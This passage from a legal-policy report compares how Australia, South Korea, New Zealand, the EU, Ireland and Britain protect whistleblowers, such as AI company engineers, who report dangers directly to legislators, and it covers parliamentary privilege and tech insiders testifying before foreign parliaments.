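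A complaint to the company does not start the 90 days. A worker who has reported only internally must still go to ASIC or APRA before approaching an MP, as a flowchart from the Human Rights Law Centre (2025) shows. Workers may also struggle to find out whether the regulator is acting. ASIC's *Whistleblower rights and protections* says the agency generally will not answer the notice unless the planned disclosure could affect action it is pursuing.

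Once these conditions are met, the law protects directors, suppliers and relatives as well as employees, and it blocks claims for breach of contract or confidentiality. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director who limited her Senate testimony because of her duties to the company, would have had a clearer position under a law like this one.

There is little evidence of how the route to legislators works in practice. In an ASIC survey, 134 companies reported receiving more than 8,000 disclosures in the year to June 2025, according to Clayton Utz's *ASIC's expectations for whistleblower programs*, but the survey did not count reports to politicians. The law firm Mallesons wrote in 2026 that many expectations about how companies should comply "remain untested". The government is reviewing the rules, and the Australian Treasury's *Statutory review of tax and corporate whistleblowing* (2026) invited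 comments until 29 July.

Queensland gives legislators a larger role, though its law mainly concerns the public sector. The Queensland Ombudsman's *Information for Members of Parliament, their role as a 'proper authority'* explains that a state MP may receive a report directly but does not investigate it. The MP may refer it to a public body, but must first assess whether doing so would create an unacceptable risk of reprisal. Neither British nor US federal whistleblower law has an equivalent rule.

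### South Korea

South Korea also protects whistleblowers who report directly to legislators. The *Act on the Protection of Public Interest Whistleblowers* (2011) lists the main recipients and leaves others to a presidential decree, which names members of the National Assembly. A member who receives a report must send it to an agency that can investigate it or to the Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission, which runs the whistleblower system.

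The law's weakness for AI insiders is that it covers only violations of listed statutes that carry criminal penalties or administrative sanctions. The list has grown from 180 statutes in 2011 to 471, according to the Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission's *「공익신고자 보호법」 조문별 해설서* (2023). The Korean text, the Ministry of Government Legislation's *공익신고자 보호법* (2011), allows a worker to report a violation that has not happened yet. But a danger that would break none of the listed statutes does not qualify, however serious it is.

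### Why other systems leave legislators out

New Zealand's *Protected Disclosures (Protection of Whistleblowers) Act 2022* defines "serious wrongdoing" to include a serious risk to public health or safety, so it covers dangers that are lawful. A worker may report serious wrongdoing at any time to the employer or to an "appropriate authority", such as the police, a regulator or an Ombudsman, but the definition of that term expressly excludes ministers and other MPs. The Public Service Commission's *Protected Disclosures Act 2022 Guidance* repeats the exclusion and adds that the Act does not protect disclosures to the media.

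A worker can report to a minister if they reasonably believe that the first recipient has mishandled the report or left the problem unsolved. The Act says that recipients should normally respond within 20 working days and must use their best endeavors to keep the worker's identity confidential. But it defines recipients as the employer and appropriate authorities, so neither rule clearly applies to a minister.

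The Act does not explain why it excludes MPs, but its stated purpose includes "timely investigation", and an ordinary MP has no power to investigate a company. Hollinrake made much the same point about British MPs, although they are on the list. New Zealand's alternative is the Ombudsman, an officer of Parliament who is independent of the government and does not run for election. This addresses the concern about politicization better than the concern about investigative power, because the Act lets Ombudsmen take over investigations of public bodies but not of private companies.

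The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 rests on a similar idea. It gives authorities duties that would be hard to impose on a politician, such as acknowledging a report within seven days and normally giving feedback within three months. The directive's preamble groups elected officials with the media and campaign groups as people through whom a worker might make information public. A worker who approaches a legislator therefore generally has to meet the conditions for public disclosure. Either an authority has already received the report and failed to take appropriate action in time, or the worker reasonably believes that one of these applies:

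- the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage;
- reporting to the authority would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success, for instance because someone might destroy evidence.

The directive covers only breaches of EU law. Since August 2026, it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A company that ignored a dangerous test result might break that rule in Europe without breaking any law in the United States.

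Ireland implemented the directive but kept a special route to ministers for current and former workers at public bodies. Since 2023, a minister who receives such a report has had to pass it to the Protected Disclosures Commissioner within 10 days, without considering its contents. This keeps a minister from burying an embarrassing report or using it against a rival. An engineer at a private AI company cannot use this route, and would need to meet conditions like the EU's for public disclosure before telling a member of the Irish parliament.

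Another argument for excluding legislators applies almost everywhere. Courts generally cannot punish a legislator for naming a whistleblower in a parliamentary speech, so a legal duty of confidentiality would be unenforceable where a breach would do the most harm. The counterargument is that a regulator can help only if it has responsibility for the problem. Where no agency oversees AI models, an engineer sent to "the relevant authority" may be told that the problem is someone else's responsibility.

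### One warning under three laws

Suppose the engineer with the explosives test works in London, Sydney or Auckland for a company that has broken no law, and emails an MP about the test before telling anyone else.

In London the engineer is probably protected. The danger to the public is a qualifying subject, so the dispute would be about whether it falls within the MP's remit. *The Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) Order 2014* has no entry for AI, but it has one for public health and safety risks "arising out of or in connection with the activities of persons at work", assigned to local authorities that enforce safety law. MPs are prescribed for every subject on the list, so the engineer could rely on that entry. The company could answer that the bomber, not its staff, creates the risk, but the engineer needs only a reasonable belief that the entry covers the subject. The MP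 would then have trouble finding a regulator to contact. The list does not include the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

In Sydney the same email is unprotected because the engineer did not report to a regulator first. The engineer could have reported to ASIC, which is a financial regulator but accepts reports of conduct that "represents a danger to the public". If the company had already released the model, the engineer could call the danger imminent, report to ASIC, send the notice and email the MP on the same day, because the statute sets no minimum gap between these steps. If the release was months away, the danger would be harder to call imminent and the engineer would probably have to wait 90 days, during which the company might release the model.

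In Auckland the email is unprotected too, and waiting would not change that. The engineer should report to an appropriate authority, and could go to a minister if that authority failed to deal with the problem. Workers keep their protection if they also tell another person in confidence to get advice on whether or how to make a protected disclosure, so before going to a minister, the engineer could ask an MP where to take the test result, but could not ask the MP to act on it.

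When a danger breaks no law, the British rule gives an engineer the quickest protected access to a legislator. All three countries also stop confidentiality agreements from defeating disclosures that follow the rules, which US law does only in part. No published figures show how many reports reach legislators under any of these laws. In New Zealand even the total number of reports is unclear, because organizations did not have to report their numbers under the previous Act, according to the Institute of Directors' *The Protected Disclosures Act 2022* (2022).

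### Using parliamentary privilege to publish a secret

A legislator can sometimes publish information that a contract or court order would otherwise keep secret. In Britain this power comes from Article 9 of the Bill of Rights of 1689, which bars courts from questioning speech and proceedings in Parliament. The United States has a similar rule in its Speech or Debate Clause, as do Australia and New Zealand in their own laws.

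The clearest example involved five employees who had settled misconduct complaints against a businessman under nondisclosure agreements. In October 2018 the Court of Appeal in London temporarily barred *The Daily Telegraph* from publishing the allegations. Two days later Peter Hain, a Labour member of the House of Lords, told the chamber that the businessman was the retailer Philip Green. Newspapers could then report what Hain had said. Green denied unlawful behavior and dropped his case early the next year.

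Hain was not a prescribed person, so whistleblower law would not automatically have protected an employee who told him, although privilege protected his own speech. Critics objected that one politician had overridden judges who had heard the evidence and were still considering the case. An AI company could fairly make the same objection if an MP read out a trade secret before a court had decided whether the public needed to know it.

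Parliamentary privilege protects the source much less reliably than the legislator. *Parliamentary Privilege and Public Interest Disclosures* (Rodrigues 2010) explains that some of a member's immunities can extend to others involved in parliamentary proceedings. These immunities usually cover committee witnesses but may not cover someone who merely sends a legislator information. In *Rowley v Armstrong* (2000), a Queensland judge held that an informant who contacted a senator was not taking part in parliamentary proceedings and so could be sued for defamation.

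Telling a legislator can still be worth the risk. In 2005 Toni Hoffman, a nurse at Bundaberg Base Hospital in Queensland, told a state MP about a surgeon whose patients she believed were dying unnecessarily. She had already complained inside the hospital. The MP raised the matter in the state parliament, and public inquiries followed.

Parliamentary privilege can work against a whistleblower who later sues an employer. In a 2021 case, the Federal Court of Australia considered whether privilege prevented a whistleblower from proving disclosures connected with a parliamentary committee. An insider who gives evidence to a committee should therefore also report separately to a regulator, so that a court has a document it can examine.

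### American insiders before foreign parliaments

Foreign parliaments have wanted evidence about American technology companies for the same reason as Congress, and have sometimes compelled people to provide it. In November 2018 Ted Kramer, whose company was suing Facebook in California, visited London with internal Facebook documents that the California court had sealed. A House of Commons committee sent an official to his hotel and ordered him to hand them over. The committee published about 250 pages the following month, and Facebook could not stop it. Although the committee had compelled Kramer to hand over the documents, the California judge ordered him to surrender his laptop for examination.

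Former employees have also testified voluntarily. Sophie Zhang, a data scientist who had worked on fake accounts at Facebook, gave evidence in October 2021 to a joint committee examining Britain's draft Online Safety Bill. She had turned down a severance payment of about $64,000 that would have barred her from disparaging the company. Frances Haugen appeared before the same committee a week later, 20 days after her Senate testimony, and addressed the European Parliament and French legislators that November.

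Britain passed the Online Safety Act in 2023, a year after the EU adopted its Digital Services Act. Both proposals predated Haugen's disclosures, but the British committee was still deciding what the bill should say and could use her evidence immediately, while senators in Washington still had to agree on whether to regulate at all. An AI insider may similarly have more influence in a foreign parliament that is already writing or revising an AI law.

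Reporting to a foreign legislator carries greater legal risks. A report to a British MP is not a report to a "Member of Congress", so Sarbanes-Oxley and the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not cover it on that basis. British employment law might help an engineer at a company's London office, but generally not one in San Francisco. A foreign committee usually cannot compel a witness who stays in the United States, so that witness cannot rely on a friendly subpoena. Article 9 binds British courts but does not bind American judges or arbitrators.

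Sarah Wynn-Williams's case shows the practical effect. She had testified to the Senate, but Meta barred her from engaging with the British Parliament. In September 2025 the Labour MP Louise Haigh described Wynn-Williams's situation in the House of Commons instead. Haigh could speak without risking a lawsuit, but she could not answer questions about what Wynn-Williams had seen at Meta.
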